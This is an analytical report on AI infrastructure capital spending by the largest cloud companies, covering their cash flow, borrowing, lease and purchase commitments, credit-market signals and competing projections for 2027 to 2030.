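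### What carries over to AI

Unit costs fell in both earlier booms, and the cost of computing power is falling now. The cost of installing solar power fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to Kizhakedath, and each dollar of hyperscaler spending has recently bought about 45% more computing power every year. Capex could therefore peak well before annual additions of computing power do, as in solar power.

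Optical fiber lasts for decades, so after 2000 telecommunications companies could use what they had already laid instead of buying more. Microsoft expects its servers to last six years. If AI companies overbuild, they will have to replace chips much sooner, which should make any slump shorter. But the surplus chips will also lose most of their value before demand can catch up. Carpinelli and colleagues count these short replacement cycles among the medium-term risks to the economy.

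Rapid growth can also shorten the useful life of a long-lasting asset. Odlyzko noted that companies were selling undersea cable capacity under 25-year contracts. A customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years, so he argued that the contract was useful for only about three years. AI laboratories have signed commitments running as late as 2045, though a contract for power or buildings should stay useful longer than one for particular chips.

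The telecommunications boom relied much more on debt than the AI boom has so far. S&P Global found that in 2021 S&P 500 companies held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capex, three times the level at the dot-com peak. They have since been using up that cash, partly to pay for AI, and S&P Global considers the main risk to be a shift from cash to debt before the investments produce returns.

The hyperscalers also have other income, which is the strongest reason to expect their boom to last longer than the telecommunications one. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for data centers with profits from retail, advertising and software, whereas many of the new fiber companies had little except the networks they were building. The hyperscalers are therefore less likely to be forced to stop, but they can also keep spending for years after it has stopped making financial sense.

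OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of the cloud companies' signed contracts, but they are less secure than the cloud companies because they have no older business to support them. Spending is also concentrated among a few buyers, as it was in solar power, where one government's decision ended the growth of the world market. The five largest hyperscalers' share of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, so cuts by two or three of them would be enough to make total spending fall.

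## Cash flow, borrowing and commitments

In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest hyperscalers together spent more cash on property and equipment than their operations generated. Further growth in capital spending therefore depends on lenders and shareholders as well as the companies' own plans. In November 2026, investors were still supplying the money but charging more for it.

### When spending overtakes cash flow

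In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the five companies' operating cash flow and cash capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year and cash capex about 70% a year. If those trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving the group with no free cash flow.

At those rates, capex as a share of operating cash flow rises by 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). The time left until a company's free cash flow reaches zero is then:

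years to crossing = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

If the ratio of capital spending to operating cash flow grows by about 40% a year, a company that now puts half of its operating cash flow into capital spending will be spending all of it in about 2.1 years. A company that now puts in 80% will reach that point in about eight months.

The crossing date changed little when Epoch AI started the cash flow line at different points. Starts from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2023 put the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and adjusting for seasonality delayed the crossing by about a quarter. But Epoch AI varied only the start of the cash flow line, and an earlier start for capex would have delayed the crossing.

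Epoch AI's forecast for the five companies' combined free cash flow was right. Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, reported in November that the total was negative in the third quarter. Epoch AI's forecast dates for individual companies were less accurate.

| Company | Date when the trend lines cross | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | No comparable figure |
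| Amazon | Around June 2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative for the second quarter in a row |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters before the date when its trend lines cross, and Meta's turned negative about a year before. A single company's cash flow is much less regular than the total for all five, so either company could have positive quarters again before then.

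### The third-quarter accounts

The four largest companies had free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, according to Platformonomics, 70% less than the $209.1 billion of a year earlier. The 12-month total was still $150.6 billion in June, so most of the fall came in the third quarter of 2026, when free cash flow was about $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. If fourth-quarter free cash flow is also that much lower than a year earlier, the 12-month total will turn negative.

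Alphabet's operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the third quarter, but its free cash flow fell to negative $9.1 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Capex more than doubled to $51.4 billion, while Alphabet deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment from its profit. The other $43 billion had been spent but had not yet reduced its earnings.

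Operating cash flow also fell, by 13% to $42.3 billion, which left free cash flow of −$9.1 billion. Analysts had expected −$2.7 billion, according to 凤凰AI研究院, a research group at the Chinese news site ifeng.

Some of the shortfall may not recur. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory as it began selling complete systems built on its own AI chips. Without those two outflows, free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion. But even over the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow grew by 13%, much less than the 23% in Epoch AI's trend for the group.

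### Bonds and new shares

The five companies sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026 up to early November, including $67 billion in the last week of that period. The total was equal to 36% of their expected capex for the year and already exceeded Goldman Sachs's forecast for all of 2026. Goldman had predicted that Microsoft would not need to borrow that quarter, but Microsoft announced a bond sale less than a day later.

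*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) reports bond sales of about $99 billion by Amazon, about $80 billion by Alphabet, and $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle. These add up to $229 billion, which is Goldman's total without the last week's $67 billion. Brill's figures therefore probably stop in late October, which would explain why he lists Microsoft as the only company that had not borrowed.

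Microsoft's bond sale raised $25 billion and was its first US investment-grade issue in more than nine years (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*). Orders overstate demand somewhat, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more than they want. Even so, Microsoft could clearly have borrowed more.

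Alphabet also sold shares. In June 2026 it raised $20.5 billion from a public offering, $10 billion from an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway and $19 billion from preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones, according to Alphabet (2026). It sold another $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter. It bought back no shares in the first nine months of the year.

Including bonds, Alphabet raised about $142 billion in those nine months, while its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion. It spent some of the money on acquisitions, including $29.5 billion on the security company Wiz, and added much of the rest to its reserves. At the end of June it held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities. Heavy borrowing is therefore poor evidence that a company has run out of money.

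Lynam thought some of the autumn's bond sales were early funding for 2027 by companies that feared borrowing would become harder. Meta told investors in a filing that it needed to secure capital before competitors used up the sources of finance. Goldman expects the five companies to sell another $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and investors to lend about $300 billion more to individual data-center projects.

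### Leases and jointly owned projects

A company can also get a data center without paying the full cost of building it. Meta's share of the expected $41 billion cost of its sites in Louisiana and Texas is 20%, or $8.2 billion, and outside investors provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029, according to Platformonomics.

Meta therefore pays most of its costs later, as rent. If, for example, the partners wanted to recover their $32.8 billion over 20 years with a return of 6.5% a year, Meta would have to pay them about $3 billion a year, or about $60 billion in total. If Meta accounts for the contracts as operating leases, the rent will reduce its operating cash flow.

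The arrangement makes free cash flow look better until 2028 and worse for many years afterward. A forecaster who sees capex growth slow therefore has to check whether the company is building less or renting more.

Goldman counts $1.7 trillion of lease commitments at the five companies. More than three quarters of that is for leases that have not begun, so it does not yet appear on any balance sheet. In the spring, the rating agency Moody's had put data-center leases missing from balance sheets at more than half a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing*. The two counts may cover different companies, but the amount has grown fast.

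Some companies also guarantee other firms' payments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Alphabet had provided $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet may have to cover the rent, but it can take over the building or sublet it. Alphabet would mostly have to pay when AI companies are doing badly, which is also when it would least need the space.

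### What purchase commitments show about future spending

Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Its purchase commitments had risen by nearly $500 billion in the second quarter, to $811 billion, according to 智通财经's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026).

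Most of this money is for servers, chips and other technical equipment, under long-term supply agreements and open purchase orders. The total also includes inventory, content licenses and take-or-pay energy contracts, under which Alphabet pays for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less.

These contracts are firmer than the AI laboratories' announcements. Where the quantity or price can vary, Alphabet counts only the minimum it has to pay, and it leaves out energy contracts with no minimum. It warns that the amounts can change with the timing of deliveries. A supplier that depends on a few large customers might also agree to a delay rather than enforce a contract, so some committed payments may be made later than scheduled.

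Of the June total, $200.7 billion, or about a quarter, was due within a year, roughly as much as Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026. The two sums only partly overlap, because the commitments include energy, content and chips for resale, which are not capex. Still, the contracts make a sharp cut in spending before mid-2027 unlikely.

Alphabet's existing contracts are weaker evidence of its spending in later years. Another $610 billion was due after June 2027. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $122 billion a year, well below what Alphabet is spending now. Alphabet will no doubt sign more contracts, but the existing ones do not show that its spending will keep growing.

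Leases run for longer. By June, Alphabet had signed $85.2 billion of leases that would begin between 2026 and 2031, with non-cancelable terms of one to 26 years. By September, the figure was $130.5 billion.

Goldman counts $1.9 trillion of unconditional purchase commitments across the five companies, nearly half of it Alphabet's. Of this, $685 billion is due by the end of 2027, or about $550 billion a year. Some of it pays for computing capacity rented from other firms. Analysts have already included part of the rest in their capex estimates.

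The commitments also make it harder for companies to stop buying servers if demand falls, which Amazon has said it would do. Promising to buy chips for several years makes a company's spending easier to predict but increases its losses if demand is lower than expected.

### Why lenders may be right to stay calm

All five companies are profitable, and Epoch AI notes that their profits have been rising. According to Brill, who heads North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their annual EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) has risen by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of additional debt for each additional dollar of annual EBITDA, a modest ratio for a large company.

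EBITDA leaves out depreciation, though, so it overstates how much these companies can repay lenders. A company that has to replace its servers every six years needs some of its EBITDA to buy new ones. The article discloses that Invesco's portfolios may also hold the companies' bonds.

Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. In August 2026, S&P Global Ratings also forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at the five companies and SpaceX, with a recovery in 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter, so the forecast may prove too pessimistic for that company, at least for 2026.

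Both forecasts assume that capex growth will slow while revenue growth speeds up. If Epoch AI's two trends instead continued after crossing at roughly $200 billion a quarter, capex would exceed operating cash flow by about $310 billion in 2027, 50% more than Brill expects. Forecasters have predicted slower capex growth several times since 2023 and have mostly been wrong. They have a better reason this time because the companies can no longer pay for faster growth out of income. If growth does not slow, the companies will need to borrow much more than these forecasts imply.

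Strong credit ratings give these companies room to borrow. Microsoft has the highest rating, AAA. Goldman thinks AI-related companies would be unlikely to lose access to the bond market even if their ratings fell several steps, because most are rated near the top of the scale.

### Signs of strain in credit markets

A credit spread is the extra yield a company pays on its bonds compared with a government. In early November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies reported that corporate bond spreads had clearly widened and that investors were less willing to finance AI projects, according to 观点网's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

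New AI bonds were also becoming harder to sell at existing prices. A company usually has to offer a slightly higher yield on a new bond than on its old ones. Goldman found that this extra yield averaged about 18 basis points for AI-related bonds in early November, compared with about 8 since the start of 2025 and less than 7 for other companies' bonds in November. An extra 10 basis points on a $25 billion issue adds $25 million a year in interest, far too little to change a decision about a data center. The increase matters mainly because it suggests that investors already hold a lot of this debt and want more compensation to buy more.

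Prices for insurance against default vary much more between companies. In late October, insuring Meta's debt cost 116 basis points a year and insuring Oracle's cost about 275, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A standard approximation turns these prices into a yearly chance of default:

chance of default = insurance price ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)

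If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed, the price of insurance against default implies a chance of default of about 1.9% a year for Meta and 4.6% for Oracle. The real chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. But the gap still suggests that investors consider Oracle riskier. Oracle's capex overtook its operating cash flow first, and it relies heavily on a single customer, OpenAI.

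The rating agencies have also become more cautious. In September Moody's put the hyperscalers' financial commitments at $2.8 trillion, eight times the 2023 level. In late October S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's rating, partly because of obligations that do not appear on the balance sheet.

The wider bond market recovered quickly from the early November strain. Spreads on US investment-grade bonds were about 89 basis points on November 4, and Lynam expected them to rise slightly above their March high of 93 before early December. By the end of November, Brill put them in the high 70s. Goldman and Brill may use different indexes, but lenders in general do not appear to have pulled back. The strain was concentrated in AI debt, especially that of weaker borrowers.

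### The $500 billion pledge for Nvidia's customers

In August 2026, six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, pledged to mobilize $500 billion to help Nvidia's customers buy its chips. These customers ranged from OpenAI and Anthropic to much smaller start-ups. By mid-November the firms had not deployed any money, according to *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026).

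The Wall Street firms that pledged to mobilize $500 billion in financing for Nvidia had signed a memorandum of a few pages that did not oblige them to raise anything, according to 金融界's *华尔街承诺为英伟达动员5000亿美元融资，至今尚未投放一分钱* (2026). Nvidia and the investors disagreed mainly over who would bear the losses. Nvidia offered to guarantee at most 25% of a project's cost, and the investors wanted more.

If lenders financed all of a $10 billion project, the borrower failed, and the chips sold for half their cost, the loss would be $5 billion. If Nvidia's guarantee covered the first losses, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion and the lenders would lose the other $2.5 billion. Lenders have to take the risk of such a loss seriously because AI chips lose value quickly.

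Three months without a deal is not long for a new kind of loan. The parties were still negotiating a first one, which they expected to complete in 2027 at the earliest. Lenders were also willing to finance some AI chips. In June, Apollo and Blackstone had announced a deal to help Broadcom arrange $35 billion of chip financing for Anthropic.

The hyperscalers do not need Nvidia's program, since they can sell bonds in their own names. They could still suffer if it fails, because AI laboratories that cannot raise enough money may be unable to pay for data centers that the hyperscalers have already borrowed to build.

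## Projections for 2027 to 2030

By November 2026, forecasts of capital spending in 2027 ranged from $1.04 trillion to $1.64 trillion, partly because some covered four companies and others as many as nine. Forecasters disagree far more about later years. Analysts expect spending to level off at a little over $1 trillion a year, but if the recent trend continued, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2030.

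### Forecasts for 2027

In early November, the consensus forecast for capital spending by the four largest companies was $1.04 trillion, according to 观点网. With Oracle included, the September consensus was $1.1 trillion and Goldman Sachs forecast $1.2 trillion, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. S&P Global Ratings, which counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler, expected more than $1.3 trillion, Gibson reported.

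TrendForce forecasts that nine companies will spend $1.531 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026). The nine are the five American companies plus China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The highest forecast is Morgan Stanley's $1.641 trillion, reported in Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026). It covers eight companies, although the title refers to four.

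| Forecast | Date in 2026 | Companies | Capex in 2027 | Growth from 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, from 观点网 | November | The four | $1.04 trillion | About 42% | Brokerage analysts' company models |
| Consensus, from الاقتصادية | September | The five | $1.1 trillion | About 38% | Brokerage analysts' company models |
| Goldman Sachs, from الاقتصادية | September | The five | $1.2 trillion | 54% | Strategists' own forecast, set above the consensus |
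| S&P Global Ratings, from Gibson | August | The five and SpaceX | More than $1.3 trillion | Not comparable | Credit analysts' models |
| TrendForce, from 东方财富网 | October | The five and four Chinese companies | $1.531 trillion | 60% | Research on servers and components |
| Morgan Stanley, from Insider Monkey | November | Eight | $1.641 trillion | Not comparable | Bank's own research |

Oracle accounts for the whole gap between the two consensus figures, $1.04 trillion and $1.11 trillion. It has forecast about $70 billion of capital spending for the year to May 2027.

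TrendForce's 2027 forecast, which covers nine companies, is $431 billion above the consensus for five. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* puts TrendForce's 2026 total for the nine at $957 billion, compared with about $800 billion for the five. If the nine grew at the consensus rate of 38%, they would spend about $1.32 trillion in 2027. On that calculation, half of the gap comes from the extra companies and half from TrendForce's faster growth forecast.

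The extra companies probably explain only part of the $157 billion difference between the two 2026 totals, because TrendForce also seems to count more spending at the American companies. Its forecast of 106% growth in 2026 implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, only about $50 billion more than the American five. TrendForce expected the Chinese companies' spending to grow by more than 80% in 2026, which would bring it to roughly $100 billion.

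Applying TrendForce's 60% growth to the five companies' $800 billion gives $1.28 trillion. The consensus, Goldman and TrendForce forecasts then range from $1.1 trillion to $1.28 trillion, so they differ much less than the published totals do. Morgan Stanley probably expects faster growth than any of them, because its forecast implies growth of at least 71% if its eight companies spent no more in 2026 than TrendForce's nine.

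### Higher prices in the 2027 forecasts

Spending can grow faster without buying more computers. TrendForce had earlier forecast that the same nine companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of nearly 50%. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) cites higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers that demand payment in advance as the reasons for raising the growth forecast to 60%. On the $957 billion base, the extra ten percentage points equal about $96 billion. The prepayments also bring forward later spending, which could make growth in 2028 look weaker.

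Memory chips are the main source of the price increases. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce then expected total capex to grow 50% in 2027. At that rate, for every $100 of capex in 2026, memory spending would rise from $47 to $102, and spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

Those shares look too high. Alphabet put about 35% of its technical infrastructure spending into data centers in the third quarter of 2026. If a typical cloud company did the same in 2027 and spent 68% on memory, it would have nothing left for processors. Memory may well account for much of the growth, but probably not all of it.

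### What the companies have said about 2027

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have said their spending will rise in 2027 but have not given totals for the year. In October Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly", according to Platformonomics. Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year.

Amazon also said the spending was for its cloud business, which it believes can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would nearly double the business's revenue in two years. When asked about the capital required, the company told analysts that it could fund the plan.

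Meta's plans are harder to interpret. It has disclosed more than $800 billion in future spending commitments, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), but these cover several years and include leases. Meta also expects its Muse AI to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. It would then need fewer chips per user, but cheaper AI could also attract many more users. Of the five companies, only Oracle has a figure that extends into 2027, at $70 billion for the year to May 2027.

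Platformonomics concluded from these statements that the four largest companies would probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. That is close to the consensus, so analysts seem to have taken the statements at face value.

### Two shapes for 2028 to 2030

The consensus forecast for annual spending changes little after 2027. Vanguard puts it at about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Adding the $777 billion for 2026 gives about $5.4 trillion, close to the $5.3 trillion that S&P Global found in analysts' forecasts for the five companies. In June, Goldman Sachs also forecast $5.3 trillion by the end of 2030, but for only four companies, according to investingLive. Subtracting up to $725 billion for 2026 leaves about $1.1 trillion a year for 2027 to 2030.

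Epoch AI's trend grows by 72% a year from a projected $770 billion in 2026, reaching $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $6.7 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate is 66% to 78%, which gives a range of roughly $6 trillion to $8 trillion in 2030.

The damped path starts from the same $770 billion, but each year's growth rate is 80% of the previous one. The table compares both paths with US GDP. Goldman Sachs equates $581 billion of AI investment with 1.8% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026. If GDP grows 4.5% a year, not adjusted for inflation, it will be about $38.5 trillion in 2030.

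| Year | Consensus | Share of US GDP | Damped trend | Share of US GDP | Full trend | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 3.3% | $1.2 trillion | 3.6% | $1.3 trillion | 3.9% |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 3.4% | $1.8 trillion | 5.0% | $2.3 trillion | 6.5% |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 3.0% | $2.4 trillion | 6.6% | $3.9 trillion | 10.6% |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 3.1% | $3.1 trillion | 8.2% | $6.7 trillion | 17.5% |

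These shares overstate the burden on the US economy because the companies build data centers worldwide. Goldman Sachs's figures imply world output of about $110 trillion in 2026. If that also grows by 4.5% a year, spending in 2030 would equal about 5% of world output under the full trend and about 0.9% under the consensus.

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. He estimates that AI investment inside the United States will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. The consensus forecast would stay within the historical range even when all the companies' worldwide spending is compared with US GDP, but the full trend would exceed that range in 2028.

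The consensus forecast implies that growth will drop from about 40% in 2027 to 9% in 2028 and then stop. Other forecasters also expect a sharp slowdown in 2028. Goldman's strategists forecast growth of 12%, to $1.4 trillion, and Morgan Stanley forecasts 7%. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes in its models faster revenue growth and slower capex growth that year. In August 2025, analysts expected a similar slowdown in 2026, but it did not happen.

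Even if spending stopped growing, it would still be very large. According to S&P Global, analysts expect the five companies to account for 52% of S&P 500 capital spending by 2028, up from 30% in 2025. Computing capacity would keep growing, because each dollar buys more capacity every year and most of the equipment in use in 2030 will be too new to need replacing.

The full trend would require a large expansion of construction and electricity supply, as well as willing customers. At S&P Global's figure of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, $6.7 trillion would pay for 225 to 270 gigawatts of data centers in a single year. Aschenbrenner projected slightly higher spending for 2030, along with electricity use equal to all current US production.

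Financing the spending would be at least as difficult. If the five companies' operating cash flow kept growing by 23% a year from about $800 billion in 2026, it would be about $1.8 trillion in 2030. They would have to raise the other $4.9 trillion from lenders and shareholders in one year, about 17 times what they raised from bonds in 2026 up to early November.

The trend is therefore a plausible forecast for 2027 but a poor one for 2030, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. The damped path avoids both extremes and ends near Dell'Oro's forecast of more than $3 trillion for all data-center capex in 2030, though that forecast covers many more companies. The spending record does not show that 80% is the right damping rate. Halving the growth rate each year instead would give $1.4 trillion in 2030, not far above the consensus.

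### How Goldman Sachs reached $7.6 trillion

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, estimate that the whole industry will invest about $7.6 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2026 through 2031. They work for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute and present the estimate as a scenario, not a forecast. Their calculation starts with a single company's expected sales:

1. They take Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-center revenue for each year, as of early March 2026.
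2. They assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing equipment, so they divide its revenue by 0.75 to get the total.
3. They convert the total into a number of chips, at $80,500 for each chip and its share of the server.
4. They allow 3,000 watts per chip and another 20% for cooling and other overheads, which gives the power the data centers need.
5. They add $15 million per megawatt for buildings and $2.5 million per megawatt for new power supply. They leave out the part of the buildings that already exists, which they put at 15% in 2026 and 30% in 2031.

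For example, $75 billion of Nvidia sales in 2026 would imply $100 billion of computing equipment, or about 1.24 million chips. With overheads, the chips would need about 4.5 gigawatts. If the building cost applies to all of that power, new buildings would cost about $57 billion and power supply about $11 billion. The total would be $168 billion, or about $2.24 for every dollar of Nvidia sales.

The estimate rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, an average increase of 16% a year. Steady growth at that rate would add up to $6.9 trillion, less than the projected total. Most of the increase must therefore come in the early years before spending levels off, as in the consensus forecast.

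### Assumptions that change the total

Lee and Greenbaum consider the useful life of chips the most important assumption. To keep 12 million chips in service, the industry would spend $161 billion a year replacing 2 million of them if chips last six years, or $242 billion a year replacing 3 million if they last four. Over six years the difference is almost $500 billion. High rental prices for older Nvidia chips suggest useful lives of at least five or six years, but those prices may only reflect the current shortage.

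Projections also depend on building costs. Traditional cloud data centers cost about $10 million per megawatt, while the next generation of AI data centers may cost $15 million to $20 million. In the example above, raising the cost from $15 million to $19 million per megawatt would increase the total by about 9%. The effect would be slightly smaller in later years, when more of the space already exists. Over the whole period, the higher cost would add roughly $600 billion to $700 billion.

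Nvidia keeps about 75% of its data-center chip revenue as gross profit, so its customers have a strong reason to design their own chips. A company that needs a fixed amount of computing power would spend less after switching to its own chips, but one that can always use more might spend the same amount and buy more chips. Lee and Greenbaum's assumption is closer to the second case.

In Lee and Greenbaum's analysis, shortages of power, workers and electrical equipment mostly delay spending rather than reduce it. But if enough projects stall at once, investors may start to doubt that revenue will arrive in time, and companies may then cancel plans. Lee and Greenbaum thought the industry was closer to ordinary delay than to that outcome, though not by a wide margin.

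Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to have little effect on the long-run total, because manufacturers will add capacity. TrendForce's much larger estimate of memory costs for 2027 is consistent with this, since prices could be very high for a year or two and then fall. Lee and Greenbaum also expect little effect from on-site power plants. Power supply is about 7% of the total in the example, so doubling its cost would add only about 7%.

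### Why the $7.6 trillion inherits analysts' errors

Every part of the calculation is proportional to analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales. If those estimates are 30% too low, the estimates for computing equipment, buildings and power will also be 30% too low.

The projection therefore depends heavily on the date of the estimates. A month before Lee and Greenbaum's starting date, analysts raised their forecast of Nvidia's revenue by more than 27% in a week. If the estimates before that increase had been lower by the same proportion in every year, the same method would have given about $6.0 trillion.

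The $7.6 trillion total already looks low. In November Goldman Sachs forecast worldwide AI investment of $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). If spending matches those figures, $4.7 trillion of the total will be left for the following four years, which is less than $1.2 trillion a year and about a third below the 2027 level. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same spending, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

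The $7.6 trillion figure also provides only weak support for the consensus forecast of hyperscaler spending. Analysts forecast Nvidia's sales largely by estimating what hyperscalers will buy, so both totals depend on the same assumptions about a few companies.

### Correcting the consensus for past errors

A forecaster could raise the 2027 consensus by the percentage by which past forecasts were too low. The September 2024 consensus for 2025 was too low by 63%, and the October 2025 consensus for 2026 was too low by 62%. Raising the September 2026 consensus of $1.1 trillion by 63% gives about $1.8 trillion for 2027. Forecasts made at the start of each year were too low by 30% to 44%. Those errors would give $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, but they are better suited to adjusting a January forecast than an autumn one.

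The $1.8 trillion figure is hard to believe. It implies that the five companies' spending will grow by about 124%, faster than in any year since 2023, and that they will spend more than Morgan Stanley expects eight companies to spend.

The correction relies on two autumn forecasts, both from the same boom. It also assumes that analysts have not adjusted for their past errors, although they forecast growth of nearly 40% for 2027, more than they expected at the start of any of the previous three years. They had already doubled their 2027 estimate between January and September. Part of the error for 2026 came from a jump in component prices, which may not happen again on the same scale.

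The companies would now have to borrow for most of any increase in spending in 2027. Goldman's strategists, led by Ryan Hammond, expect spending to exceed the consensus by less than it has in recent quarters, and their forecast is only 9% above the consensus.

The past forecasting errors are still a reason to put the most likely outcome above $1.1 trillion. Even without a correction for those errors, Goldman's $1.2 trillion figure, TrendForce's growth rate and Epoch AI's trend all suggest that the five companies will spend $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

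### The case for a peak or a pause

Christopher Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the AI spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, and he expects credit markets to end it.

In mid-2026 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had $2.34 trillion of signed contracts still to deliver, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which Wood considers profitable, owed about half (龙, 2026, *Jefferies警告“2008时刻*). Wood compares the arrangement to unsecured lending and to the American housing market before 2008, because the cloud companies are building data centers relying on tenants' promises to pay. If the two companies paid only half of what they owe, the backlog would shrink by almost $600 billion.

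Wood also doubts the quality of the cloud companies' profits. Annual profits at the four largest rose by $222 billion to $581 billion in the year to June 2026, while a category of income made up mainly of unrealized gains on stakes in private companies rose by $224 billion. A cloud company can invest in a laboratory, sell it computing power and report a profit when the laboratory's valuation rises. Those gains bring in no cash to pay for data centers. However, they do not account for all the profit growth, since Alphabet's operating income, which excludes them, rose 30% in the third quarter.

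Wood also expects American companies to lose customers to much cheaper Chinese models. The average price of AI output had fallen 52% since May, to $0.98 per million tokens. Falling prices can mean that supply has overtaken demand, but they can also result from better chips and software, and lower prices encourage people to use more AI. The rental price of chips is a better sign of surplus capacity. In August, it and the other leading indicators in a set that Briggs tracks were all near the top of their range since 2022. Those readings support a forecast of growth over the following months, but not over several years.

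Hammond's team describes the same financial limits less dramatically. It estimates that the hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, and that they had not yet reached that level in September. For the hyperscalers to earn strong returns and AI application companies to earn high margins, customers would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications, compared with the roughly $1.5 trillion that the whole world was expected to spend on software in 2026. Cloud revenue was growing quickly, though, at 48% in the second quarter, up from 25% in 2024.

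Spending could also slow because companies cannot build fast enough. Goldman's strategists list shortages of electricity, workers and memory chips, along with restrictions on data-center construction. After the November elections, Morgan Stanley warned that new requirements for developers could delay some construction until 2029, but it did not lower its spending forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

Forecasters do not always mean the same thing by a peak. 金融界's *AI资本开支见顶，全球股市盈利“换挡”! 高盛给出2027年三大主线* (2026) reports that Goldman sees hyperscaler capex as peaking but still expects it to rise by about half in 2027. The bank's concern is with S&P 500 earnings growth, to which it expects hyperscaler capex to add 9 percentage points in 2027, down from 12 in 2026. A supplier's sales can stop growing once its customers' budgets level off, even at a record high.

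Spending is unlikely to peak in 2026. For that to happen, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft would all have to reverse what they told investors in October, and the five companies have $685 billion of unconditional purchases due by the end of 2027. A pause in 2028 is more plausible, because fewer contracts cover that year and the companies will depend more on borrowed money.

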